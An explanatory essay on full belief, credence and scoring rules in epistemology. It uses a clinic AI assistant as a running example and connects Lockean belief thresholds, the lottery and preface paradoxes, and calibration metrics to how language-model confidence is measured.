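# Full Beliefs, Credences and the Weighting of Errors in AI Systems

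## What are full belief and credence, and how is accuracy scored?

A person or an AI system can hold an opinion in two forms. It can treat a claim as simply true, which philosophers call full or outright belief, or it can have a degree of confidence in the claim, called a credence and written as a number from 0 to 1. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, have long disputed how the two fit together. The question now also matters to people who build language models, because these systems state most things flatly but will give a percentage for nearly any claim if asked.

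Suppose an AI assistant that answers questions from a clinic's patients has credence 0.95 that the clinic opens at eight tomorrow, and the same credence that two drugs on a patient's list are safe together. Should it treat both claims as true when it answers the patient? If both turn out false, should whoever grades the assistant count two equal mistakes? A bad drug reaction could harm a patient far more than a half-hour wait outside a locked clinic. Since the credences are the same, any reason for handling the claims differently must come from something else.

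### Belief, suspension and credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes an all-or-nothing picture of belief, in which a reasoner can take three attitudes to a claim. The assistant can believe that the clinic opens at eight, believe that it does not, or do neither, which is called suspension.

Full belief differs from a high credence in how the reasoner uses it. Julia Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* gives the case of someone choosing what to take to a vegan brunch. If she fully believes that the cookies contain no animal products, she plans without considering that they might contain butter. If she only has a high credence that they contain none, she still considers that possibility and may plan quite differently. Full belief in this sense doesn't require certainty. People believe many things they wouldn't bet their house on,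 and most theorists think this is rational.

Credences draw finer distinctions than full beliefs. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the sum and about 0.9 in the sunshine. Michael Titelbaum, in the opening chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), reports that most theorists take the number to be part of the attitude and not part of the claim, so a credence of 0.9 in sunshine is not a belief that "the chance of sun is 0.9". One reason is that a small child can be more confident of one thing than another without having any concept of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had earlier defined a credence as the rate at which a person would bet, but theorists now tend to treat betting as one sign of a credence among many.

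### The probability rules and expected utility

Most formal work assumes that rational credences obey the probability rules, of which there are three.

- No credence is below 0.
- A claim that cannot be false has credence 1. "The clinic opens at eight or it doesn't" is such a claim.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. With 0.95 on opening at eight and 0.03 on opening at nine, the assistant must have 0.98 on "eight or nine".

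Under these rules, the assistant's credence that the clinic does *not* open at eight must be 0.05. Its credence that the clinic opens before noon must be at least 0.95, because opening at eight entails opening before noon. Its credence that the clinic opens at eight *and* the drugs are safe must be at least 0.90 and at most 0.95. If the two matters are independent, that credence is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

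An expectation is an average weighted by credences. Titelbaum is 10% confident that he will go to his office on two days this week, 60% confident of one day and 30% confident of none, so he expects 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.8 days. An expectation need not be a possible outcome. Expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over the values of the outcomes, and according to standard decision theory an agent should maximise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a right answer to either question is worth 1 to the patient, that a wrong answer is worth −5 for the opening time and −200 for the drugs, and that referring the patient to a member of staff is worth 0. Answering has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70 for the opening time and 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 200 = −9.05 for the drugs. The assistant should therefore answer the question about the opening time and refer the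 patient to staff for the question about the drugs.

That calculation concerns action. Epistemic utility theory, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), applies the same method to epistemic utility, a number for how good a belief or credence is, given the facts, apart from its practical use. By this measure, the errors about the locked door and the drug reaction look equally bad, since the assistant put 0.95 on a falsehood in both cases. A grader who wants the drug error to weigh more must either include the practical stakes in the measure or find an epistemic reason why truth about drugs is worth more than truth about opening hours.

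### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. So a credence of 0.95 in a true claim is more accurate than one of 0.7, and a credence of 0.95 in a false claim is very inaccurate. Even a single credence in a single claim can be accurate or inaccurate in this sense.

A reasoner is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Calibration therefore makes sense only over many claims. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a version of this idea in 1926, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* quotes. Ramsey wrote that if a man is always going to think the same way about yellow toadstools, his best degree of confidence that a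 given one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

The condition in Ramsey's remark matters because a reasoner that thinks the same way about every case can be calibrated and still nearly useless. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, gave an example in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). A forecaster had given a probability of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. Someone who said "30%" all ten times would have been perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts would not have helped anyone tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones.

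This person lacks discrimination, which means having higher confidence in the claims that turn out true than in those that turn out false. Researchers on language models usually measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 for the constant forecaster. Brier found the opposite problem in a longer series of 85 forecasts. Rain was related to the stated probability, so the forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but his probabilities were off and he needed to adjust his scale.

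### Three ways to put a number on it

A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the truth is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the truth value *y*, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the reasoner gave to what actually happened. It is −ln *p* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. For both scores lower is better. (Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, and Brier himself added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those given here.)

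| Stated probability | Brier, claim true | Brier, claim false | Log, claim true | Log, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The clinic assistant's credences are in the third row. Both scores give it the same penalty for the drugs as for the opening time unless someone adds a weight. In the bottom row, a false claim stated with certainty gets a penalty of 1 under one score and an infinite penalty under the other.

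The score for a set of claims is the average of the scores for each claim. Brier's forecaster averaged 0.095 over the ten occasions, while the person who always says 30% averaged 0.21. Always saying "no rain" would have scored 0.30. The Brier score therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. The grader sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose the clinic assistant answers 100 questions. It states 0.95 on 60 of them and gets 54 right (0.90), a gap of 0.05. It states 0.60 on the other 40 and gets 20 right (0.50), a gap of 0.10. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, and its average Brier score is about 0.160.

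Suppose another assistant gives the same answers but states a confidence of 0.74, the overall share right, for every one. ECE falls to zero, but the Brier score rises to about 0.192 because the stated confidence no longer separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a system's confidence is useful, and ECE also depends on how many bins the grader chose.

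### What makes a scoring rule proper

Brier worried that forecasters would try to improve their scores by stating something other than what they thought. A *proper* scoring rule removes this incentive because a reasoner expects no other statement to score better than its actual credence. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the concept of a proper scoring rule to John McCarthy in 1956.

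For the Brier score the proof takes a line of algebra. Let a reasoner have credence *p* in a claim and state *x*. It expects the score

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

The reasoner's report *x* does not affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when *x* = *p*. With credence 0.9, reporting 0.9 gives an expected score of 0.09, while reporting either 1 or 0.8 gives 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Overstating confidence worsens the expected score as much as understating it by the same amount.

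The squared score penalises rounding up to certainty, though only slightly here, whereas an absolute-difference score, |*x* − *y*|, rewards it. Under that score, the same reasoner, with credence 0.9, expects a penalty of 0.9(1 − *x*) + 0.1*x* = 0.9 − 0.8*x*. This is 0.18 if it says 0.9 and 0.10 if it says 1, so it does best to claim certainty. The same holds for any credence above one half. An assistant that learned to minimise this score would state 1 for both the opening time and the drugs, and a reader could no longer tell a credence of 0.95 from one of 0.55.

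The absolute-difference score also favours credences that break the probability rules. Suppose the clinic opens at exactly one of seven, eight or nine, and the assistant has no idea which. Credence 1/3 in each is coherent, and it scores 4/3 in total whichever hour is right. Credence 0 in each is incoherent, since one of them must be true, yet it always scores 1, which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case of this form to argue against the absolute-difference score. The Brier score reverses the order, giving 2/3 to the coherent credences and 1 to the incoherent ones.

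This reflects a general theorem, which de Finetti and Savage began and later authors extended. If the score is continuous and strictly proper, for any set of credences that violates the probability rules there is a set that obeys them and scores better in every possible state of the world. An assistant with 0.95 on "opens at eight" and 0.15 on "doesn't open at eight" has credences that add up to 1.10. Lowering each by 0.05 improves its total Brier score from 0.025 to 0.020 if the clinic opens at eight, and from 1.625 to 1.620 if it does not. The assistant can see that it should change its credences without knowing anything about the clinic. Many epistemologists take this as the main argument that credences ought to be probabilities, though the argument is only as strong as the case for requiring a strictly proper score.

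Requiring a scoring rule to be proper narrows the choice but still leaves more than one option. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scoring rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

### Reading confidence from a language model

Scoring a model's confidence requires a number, which may or may not be a credence in the philosopher's sense. Researchers have five main ways to get one. The first is to use the *probabilities of the answer's tokens*, since a language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cautions that these probabilities do not always track whether the meaning is reliable and that commercial services may not reveal them. The second is to measure *agreement among samples* by asking the same question many times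 (20 in an example from *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026)) and seeing how often the same answer comes back. The third is to ask for *verbal confidence*. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question with its own answer and requests a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. The fourth, known as P(True), is to *ask the model whether its own answer is true* and record the probability it gives to the token "True". The fifth is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

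Verbal confidence and probes often disagree. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the same questions, verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers hardly better than chance, while probes reached an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. But *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the methods on three models and seven datasets and found that verbal confidence did best for one model (gpt-oss-20b), while probes generally did best for the other two.

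The choice of reading can change a model's score substantially. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) took three readings from each of several models on the same questions. For Phi-2, a small model, on a set of multiple-choice science questions, the True-or-False method gave a Brier score of 0.204 and an ECE of 0.064. The other two readings used token probabilities, one averaging over the answer's tokens and the other summing. Their ECEs were almost the same (0.134 and 0.131), but their Brier scores were 0.269 and 0.228. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B with the standard prompt, the three Brier scores ranged from 0.370 to 0.582, all worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.5 for every answer.

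## How confident must a reasoner be before it believes?

Suppose the clinic's staff trust the reading of their assistant's confidence, and the assistant's credence that the clinic opens at eight really is 0.95. Is that enough for the assistant to believe it? The best-known answer is the Lockean thesis, which sets a threshold for belief. A reasoner must believe a claim if its credence in the claim is above the threshold, must suspend judgment if it is below, and may do either if it is exactly at the threshold. The philosopher Richard Foley formulated the thesis in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its name to passages from 1689 in which John Locke suggested that belief is just high enough confidence.

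Dorst's *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* distinguishes several versions of the Lockean thesis. Some Lockeans hold that belief just is high credence, others that the two are distinct states that ought to match. Some set a single threshold for every claim, while others let it vary with the claim and the context.

### Deriving the threshold

A threshold picked by hand looks arbitrary, since nobody can say why it should be 0.9 and not 0.85. Epistemic utility offers a way to derive one. Carl Hempel took this route in 1962, and Easwaran (2016), in *Dr. Truthlove*, and Dorst later generalised it. Let a true belief be worth *R*, a false belief −*W* and suspension 0, where *R* and *W* are both positive. A reasoner with credence *p* in a claim then expects this much from believing it:

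*pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*

Believing beats suspending when this is above zero, which means when *p*(*R* + *W*) > *W*, or

*p* > *W*/(*R* + *W*)

So a reasoner who maximises expected epistemic utility will follow the Lockean thesis with the threshold *W*/(*R* + *W*). Only the ratio of *W* to *R* matters, because doubling both does not change the threshold.

In the clinic example with *R* = 1, if the penalty *W* for a false belief about the opening time is 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The assistant's credence of 0.95 is above it, and believing has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. If the penalty for a false belief about the drugs is 200, the threshold is 200/201, or about 0.995, and the assistant should suspend judgment. Philosophers dispute whether the danger to a patient is a good reason to set an *epistemic* penalty that high, but if *W* may differ from claim to claim, so may the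 threshold. The same formula can be used to mark tests of language models, with abstention in place of suspension.

Hempel set *R* and *W* equal, which puts the threshold at one half. Dorst argues that *W* should be larger than *R*. Suppose a true belief gained 2 points (*R*) and a false one lost only 1 (*W*). Someone about to toss a fair coin could then believe both that it will land heads and that it will land tails, and be guaranteed 2 − 1 = 1 point, which is more than the 0 for suspending judgment. But they should believe neither. Requiring *W* > *R* makes holding both beliefs a guaranteed loss, and it raises the threshold above one half.

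The derivation adds up the values of individual beliefs, but the value of a belief may depend on what else one believes. Dorst argues that a threshold for each claim still follows, provided that adding a true belief always raises the overall value, adding a false one always lowers it, and the reasoner's beliefs meet a condition against arbitrariness.

### Believing truth and avoiding error

The idea behind *R* and *W* goes back to William James's *The Will to Believe* (1897). James held that anyone seeking knowledge has two aims, which Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, gives as "Believe the truth! Avoid error!" The aims conflict, because a reasoner could reach every truth by believing everything and avoid every error by believing nothing. Anyone who wants both has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and *R* and *W* express that decision in numbers.

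Thomas Kelly pointed out in 2014 that this bears on the dispute between defenders of the *uniqueness thesis*, who hold that any body of evidence permits only one rational response, and *permissivists*, who deny it. Suppose the evidence makes 0.65 the only rational credence in some claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a reasoner with *R* = 2 and *W* = 3, whose threshold is 0.6, with another who has *R* = 1 and *W* = 2 and a threshold of about 0.67. The first must believe the claim, while the second must suspend judgment. If both ways of weighing truth against error are reasonable, uniqueness holds for their credences but fails for their beliefs. Two AI systems could likewise agree on every probability and still reasonably differ over what they treat as true.

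Kelly thought the argument might also work for credences. In a case like his, two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has credence 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has credence 0.6. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, compares this with two friends in a diner, one of whom likes salty snacks and orders fries while the other likes sweet ones and orders ice cream. Each can see that the other chose well. Horowitz then argues that the comparison fails, at least if every acceptable scoring rule is strictly proper.

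Her reason follows from strict propriety. The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize confident errors very differently, but under both of them a person expects to do best by keeping their current credence, whether it is 0.6 or 0.7. People can therefore value accuracy in different ways without having a reason to hold different credences. Full beliefs are different because the reasoner has only a few options, and a change in how heavily errors are weighted can change which one the reasoner chooses.

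Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, accepts this point but tries to defend permissivism by applying the attitude to risk to the choice of starting credences. Before any evidence arrives, a reasoner has no probabilities for calculating an expectation, so it must choose these credences by some other rule. A cautious rule gives most weight to the worst score a credence could get, which favours credences in the middle of the scale, whereas a bolder rule gives more weight to the best score. Different starting credences then usually lead to different credences once evidence comes in. Pettigrew admits that the position is fragile, since slightly stronger versions of some of its principles would bring back uniqueness or lead to contradiction. Horowitz draws a more sceptical lesson and doubts that epistemic rationality is a matter of maximising anything. If she is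 right, the derivation of the threshold is also in doubt, because it treats believing as a kind of bet.

### The lottery and the preface

Even readers who like the derivation may dislike one of its consequences, the lottery paradox. Let *R* = 1 and *W* = 9, so that the threshold is 0.9. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, a reasoner's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so the reasoner must believe that it will lose. The same holds for every other ticket. The reasoner also believes, with certainty, that one of the tickets will win, so its beliefs cannot all be true.

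The reasoner can't combine these beliefs freely either. Its credence that tickets 1 to 9 will all lose is 0.91, which is high enough for belief. Its credence that tickets 1 to 11 will all lose is 0.89, which is too low, although the reasoner believes of each ticket that it will lose. Logicians say that such beliefs are not *closed* under conjunction, meaning that one can believe A and believe B without believing "A and B".

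The preface paradox raises the same problem without a lottery, so the problem is not confined to odd cases where all the evidence is statistical. In Easwaran's version, Dr. Truthlove has written a carefully researched book and believes every claim in its main text. She also knows that every earlier book on the subject turned out to contain falsehoods, so she has good reason to believe that hers does too. These beliefs cannot all be true.

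An assistant that answers questions all day is in her position. Suppose the clinic's assistant gives 50 independent answers, with credence 0.95 in each. Its credence that all 50 are right is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so its credence that at least one is wrong is about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, it must believe each answer and also believe that at least one of them is wrong. Many people are happy to suspend judgment about a lottery ticket, but it is much harder to accept that the assistant should stop believing any of its 50 answers merely because it gave so many.

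Couldn't considerations of accuracy forbid inconsistent beliefs anyway? They do forbid some. One set of beliefs *dominates* another if it scores better however the world turns out, and it seems irrational to keep a dominated set. If *n* beliefs cannot all be true, at least one is false, so together they score at most (*n* − 1)*R* − *W*. This is below zero when

*n* < (*R* + *W*)/*R*

and then suspending on all of them is certain to do better. Larger inconsistent sets can escape. The 100 beliefs about losing tickets are sure to contain 99 truths and one falsehood, so with *R* = 1 and *W* = 9 they always score 99 − 9 = 90. A reasoner who gave them all up for the sake of consistency would throw away 90 points for certain.

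Making error more costly postpones the problem without removing it, as these figures for *R* = 1 show.

| Cost of a false belief (*W*) | Threshold | Largest inconsistent set that always loses to suspending | Smallest lottery in which the reasoner must believe that each ticket will lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 2 beliefs | 4 tickets |
| 4 | 0.800 | 4 beliefs | 6 tickets |
| 9 | 0.900 | 9 beliefs | 11 tickets |
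| 200 | 0.995 | 200 beliefs | 202 tickets |

Only a threshold of 1 would keep the reasoner's beliefs consistent in every lottery, but then it could believe almost nothing. Anyone who wants full consistency has to derive it from something other than the accuracy of individual beliefs.

### Living with inconsistent beliefs

Some philosophers conclude that full consistency is the wrong standard for belief. Fitelson, in *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, describes deductive consistency as the traditional standard of coherence for full belief and presents joint work with Easwaran that derives a standard from accuracy instead. On this approach, Dr. Truthlove may keep her beliefs about the book because no other set is certain to be more accurate. Niko Kolodny reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Daoust reports that Kolodny thinks there is no reason to be consistent as such, only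 reason to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones.

The problem arises when the reasoner uses its beliefs as premises. In classical logic anything follows from inconsistent premises, so a reasoner who treated every lottery belief as true at once could prove any claim. In practice it would have to limit how many beliefs it combines, or check its credence in the conclusion. Either way, it can no longer treat each belief as simply true and forget how sure it was, which was supposed to be what distinguished full belief.

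Dorst accepts this consequence. He agrees that people can rule out the alternatives to a claim and rely on it in their reasoning, but denies that this attitude is belief. He thinks beliefs are best guesses, partly because of how people ordinarily speak. People told that there is a 70% chance of rain readily say they think it will rain, and it sounds absurd to say that the dog is probably outside but that one doesn't think she is. If Dorst is right about the word "belief", a designer can use the derivation to decide when an AI system may offer a guess, but still needs to know when the system may take a claim for granted. Ordinary speech may not settle what "belief" means, however, because people also say "I think" to avoid a flat assertion.

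Even if beliefs may sometimes be inconsistent, a theorem that Daniel Rothschild proved in 2021 gives an exact standard for them. A set of beliefs is *Lockean-representable* at a threshold if some credences that obey the probability rules would produce exactly those beliefs. (Rothschild's own term is "almost Lockean complete", and he leaves belief optional where the credence equals the threshold.) The reasoner need not have such credences, so the standard applies even to a system that has only full beliefs. The theorem lets some claims count for more than others, as long as the ratio of *W* to *R* is the same for every claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a belief about fundamental physics scores 10 if true and loses 20 if false, while a belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park scores 1 or loses 2. Rothschild showed that a set of beliefs is Lockean-representable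 exactly when it is not dominated under any such weighting.

The lottery beliefs pass this test because the credences of 0.99 produce them. At any threshold above one half, the test rules out believing both that the clinic opens at eight and that it doesn't.

The objection in the encyclopedia concerns the words "no such weighting". Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the assistant holds that contradictory pair of beliefs. If both count equally, with *R* = 2 and *W* = 3, the pair scores −1 whatever happens, and suspending on both dominates it. But suppose "opens at eight" counts a hundred times as much, so that it scores 200 if true and −300 if false. The pair now scores 200 − 3 = 197 if the clinic opens at eight. Dropping the belief that it opens at eight would score worse in that case, and dropping the other belief would score worse if the clinic opens at some other time, so nothing dominates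 the pair. An assistant that really weighs the claims this way seems to have no reason to care about the theorem, since the pair is dominated only under weights the assistant doesn't have.

A reasoner who is unsure how much each claim matters has some reason to avoid beliefs that would be a bad choice under some weighting, but the theorem doesn't show that every reasoner must do so. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) extends Rothschild's results from beliefs at a single time to plans for revising beliefs when evidence arrives.

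### Beliefs that survive new evidence

Hannes Leitgeb wanted to keep both the Lockean thesis and consistency. In *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), he proposes that belief requires a credence that is stable as well as high. A credence is stable if it would stay above a certain level (one half, in the most permissive version) no matter what the reasoner learned, as long as the new information was compatible with what it already believes. Such beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction. They also fit a Lockean threshold, but how high that threshold must be depends on the reasoner's other credences.

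The lottery shows how the requirement works. Suppose a reasoner believes ticket 1 will lose, then learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. This news is compatible with its belief, but it lowers the reasoner's credence that ticket 1 will lose from 0.99 to 0.5, so the belief was not stable. The same is true for every other ticket, so the reasoner suspends judgment about whether each one will lose, while still believing that one will win. Many people think this is the right verdict.

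The assistant has a credence of only 0.08 that all 50 of its answers are right, so it can't believe them all together. Under closure, it then can't believe every one of them individually either, and since the answers are equally well supported, it must suspend judgment on all 50. So a reasoner with many independent and well-supported opinions may end up with hardly any beliefs.

Stability also depends on which possibilities the reasoner distinguishes. If the assistant considers only when the clinic opens, its credence of 0.95 in eight o'clock is stable, because it stays above one half after the assistant learns anything consistent with eight o'clock. Now suppose the assistant also considers which of 100 tickets will win an unrelated lottery. It could learn that either the clinic doesn't open at eight, or it does and ticket 17 wins. The first possibility had a probability of 0.05 and the second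 had 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so the credence in eight o'clock would fall to 0.0095/0.0595, or about 0.16. Considering the lottery therefore makes the credence unstable, and under the stability theory the assistant no longer believes that the clinic opens at eight. A defender can reply that people reason with a limited set of possibilities, and that a theory of belief should reflect this. But then someone has to choose the set for an AI system, and the stability theory gives little help with that choice.

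### Rewarding informative answers

Isaac Levi started from a different thought. If inquirers cared only about avoiding error they would never go beyond what they already know, so a good answer must also be informative. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out Levi's rule. The inquirer lists the possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true, and may then accept one of them, or a statement that leaves several open, or nothing new. Let *Q*(A) be the credence in a statement A. Let *M*(A) measure how little A rules out. If all the listed answers count equally, *M*(A) is the share of them that A leaves open, and 1 − *M*(A) is the information in A. The value of accepting A is a weighted average of *Q*(A) and 1 − *M*(A), and after rescaling the inquirer should simply choose the A with the highest

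*Q*(A) − *qM*(A)

The number *q* measures boldness. At *q* = 0 the inquirer accepts nothing beyond what it already knows. Levi keeps *q* at 1 or below so that accepting a contradiction is never better than accepting nothing.

In Olsson's example, a liquid will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. The inquirer has credence 0.9 in red, 0.09 in white and so 0.01 in blue. Each colour is one of three possibilities, so *M* is 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "red or white". The values are as follows.

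| What the inquirer accepts | Value at *q* = 0.3 | Value at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Red or white | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Nothing new (red, white or blue) | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The bolder inquirer concludes that the liquid will be red and may skip the experiment, while the more cautious one concludes only that it won't be blue. An earlier version of the theory, which Hempel and Levi developed independently, allowed only a definite answer or complete suspension of judgment, which ruled out the cautious inquirer's partial answer.

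The inquirer accepts a single statement and everything that follows from it, so its beliefs about the question can't conflict. If the question is which of 100 lottery tickets will win, a statement that leaves *k* tickets as possible winners has a value of *k*/100 − *qk*/100. For any *q* below 1, this value is highest at *k* = 100, so the inquirer rules out no tickets and the paradox doesn't arise.

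The lottery paradox comes back when the question changes. If someone asks whether ticket 1 will win, there are only two possible answers. At *q* = 0.3, "it will lose" has a value of 0.99 − 0.3/2 = 0.84, against 0.70 for accepting nothing new, so the inquirer believes that ticket 1 will lose. Asking the same question about each of the hundred tickets would produce the same hundred beliefs as the Lockean threshold did. Levi's rule gives consistency within one question, and a reasoner that answers many questions would need a further rule for combining its answers. Dorst objects that Hempel and Levi require closure from the outset and don't derive it from the value of truth. He thinks that without this requirement they would have ended up as Lockeans.

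Dorst's own account also lets beliefs shift with the question. Imagine that Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and that 520 other people hold one each. Dorst would say he thinks Steve will win if asked who will win, but that Steve will lose if asked whether Steve will win or lose, even though his credence that Steve will win is 0.48 both times. He explains the change by supposing that "who will win?" prompts a guess at a name and so lowers the penalty for naming the wrong person. With *R* = 1, lowering that penalty from 2 to about 0.92 reduces the threshold from 0.67 to just under 0.48.

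## What is gained by treating claims as true?

A threshold determines when a reasoner may believe something, but it doesn't explain why a reasoner that already has credences should have beliefs as well. If the clinic's assistant assigns a credence of 0.95 to an eight o'clock opening and can work out expected utilities from that number, full belief seems to add nothing. Staffel reports that philosophers sometimes call this the Bayesian challenge. They usually trace it to Richard Jeffrey, who wrote in 1970 that he could not clearly see what was left of belief after Frank Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of it. MacFarlane (2023) surveys the replies in *Belief*. Some say that beliefs simplify decisions, others say that they supply the premises of practical reasoning, and MacFarlane thinks they help people coordinate.

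Ordinary belief seems to involve more than a high probability. Harman (2008; first published 1986), in *Change in View*, describes Mary, who has bought a ticket in a state lottery. Her ticket is more likely to lose than many newspaper stories are to be right. Yet people readily say that Mary knows what she read in the paper, but hesitate to say that she is entitled to believe her ticket will lose. If she did believe it, her buying the ticket would be hard to explain.

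### Too many probabilities

The same book argues that reasoning with credences costs too much. The argument has four steps.

1. To be ready to update on whatever it may learn, a reasoner needs a probability for every combination of the claims it has a view on.
2. The number of combinations doubles with each further claim.
3. No reasoner with limited memory and time can handle that many.
4. A reasoner that treats claims as simply true or false only has to keep a list of them.

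The claims "the clinic opens at eight" and "the two drugs are safe together" can be true or false in four combinations. The probabilities of these combinations add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. Assigning a probability to every combination of *n* yes-or-no claims takes 2^*n* − 1 numbers. For 20 claims that is 1,048,575, which is a lot for a person but not for a computer. For 300 claims it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a clinic's assistant will have views on far more than 300 things.

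The obvious reply is that a Bayesian network avoids storing all the combinations. For each claim, it stores only how probable the claim is given the few claims that directly influence it, known as its parents. Suppose whether the clinic opens at eight depends directly on whether tomorrow is a public holiday, whether the manager is ill and whether the road has flooded. Those three claims can be true or false in eight combinations, so the network needs only eight numbers for the opening time. A network of twenty claims with at most three parents each needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers.

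Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed these networks in the 1980s, was also thinking about human reasoners. According to Kinney's *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, the puzzle behind Pearl's classic paper on them is how people do something like probabilistic updating with hardly any effort. Someone who sees clouds becomes more confident of rain, although under the textbook rule they would have to revise a joint probability distribution over everything they have a view on.

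The calculations can still be hard even when less is stored. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that working out exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is, in general, *NP-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and every known method for solving such a problem takes impractically long on some large cases. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the probabilities to within a guaranteed fixed error is also NP-hard in general.

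Full beliefs can make these calculations easier. Staffel notes Cooper's finding that networks are easier to work with when the truth values of many claims are known. A reasoner who treats a claim as true reasons as if it knew the claim's truth value. In Staffel's example, someone wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match is.

| Place | Credence that the match is there | Credence in rain if it is |
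|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The full calculation gives 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772. If the person simply believes that the match is in New York or Boston, they can take the average of 0.7 and 0.9, which is 0.8. This answer is slightly wrong, but it takes much less work.

The hardness results concern only the worst cases, though, and inference in many networks is easy. Full belief has the same problem, since checking whether a set of beliefs in propositional logic can all be true is NP-hard. Staffel also thinks that Harman was wrong to reject reasoning with credences altogether, because he assumed that it would require a complete store of conditional probabilities. People seem to use shortcuts instead. Psychologists have found, for example, that people shift their opinions too little when evidence comes in,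 and that they are better at judging how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis than how probable the hypothesis then is. So the difficulty of computing with credences gives a limited reasoner a good reason to treat some claims as true some of the time, but no reason to give up credences.

### Managing the beliefs has a cost too

Staffel thinks most reasoning mixes full beliefs and credences, as in the tennis case, where the person took the pair of cities for granted and kept credences about everything else. What people take for granted also changes with the context. You might tell a friend that your bus gets in at six, but start to consider that it might be delayed once you learn that arriving late would be very bad.

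Each such change affects the other credences. Once the tennis fan rules out Los Angeles, the credences in New York and Boston should each rise from 0.48 to 0.5 so that they add up to 1. John Harsanyi in 1985, and later Roger Clarke, proposed that a reasoner should adjust its credences exactly as if it had learned that the match wasn't in Los Angeles. Staffel calls this *pseudo-conditionalization*. It keeps the credences coherent, but it is the same calculation as ordinary updating, so a reasoner that adopted beliefs to avoid hard calculations would still have to do them.

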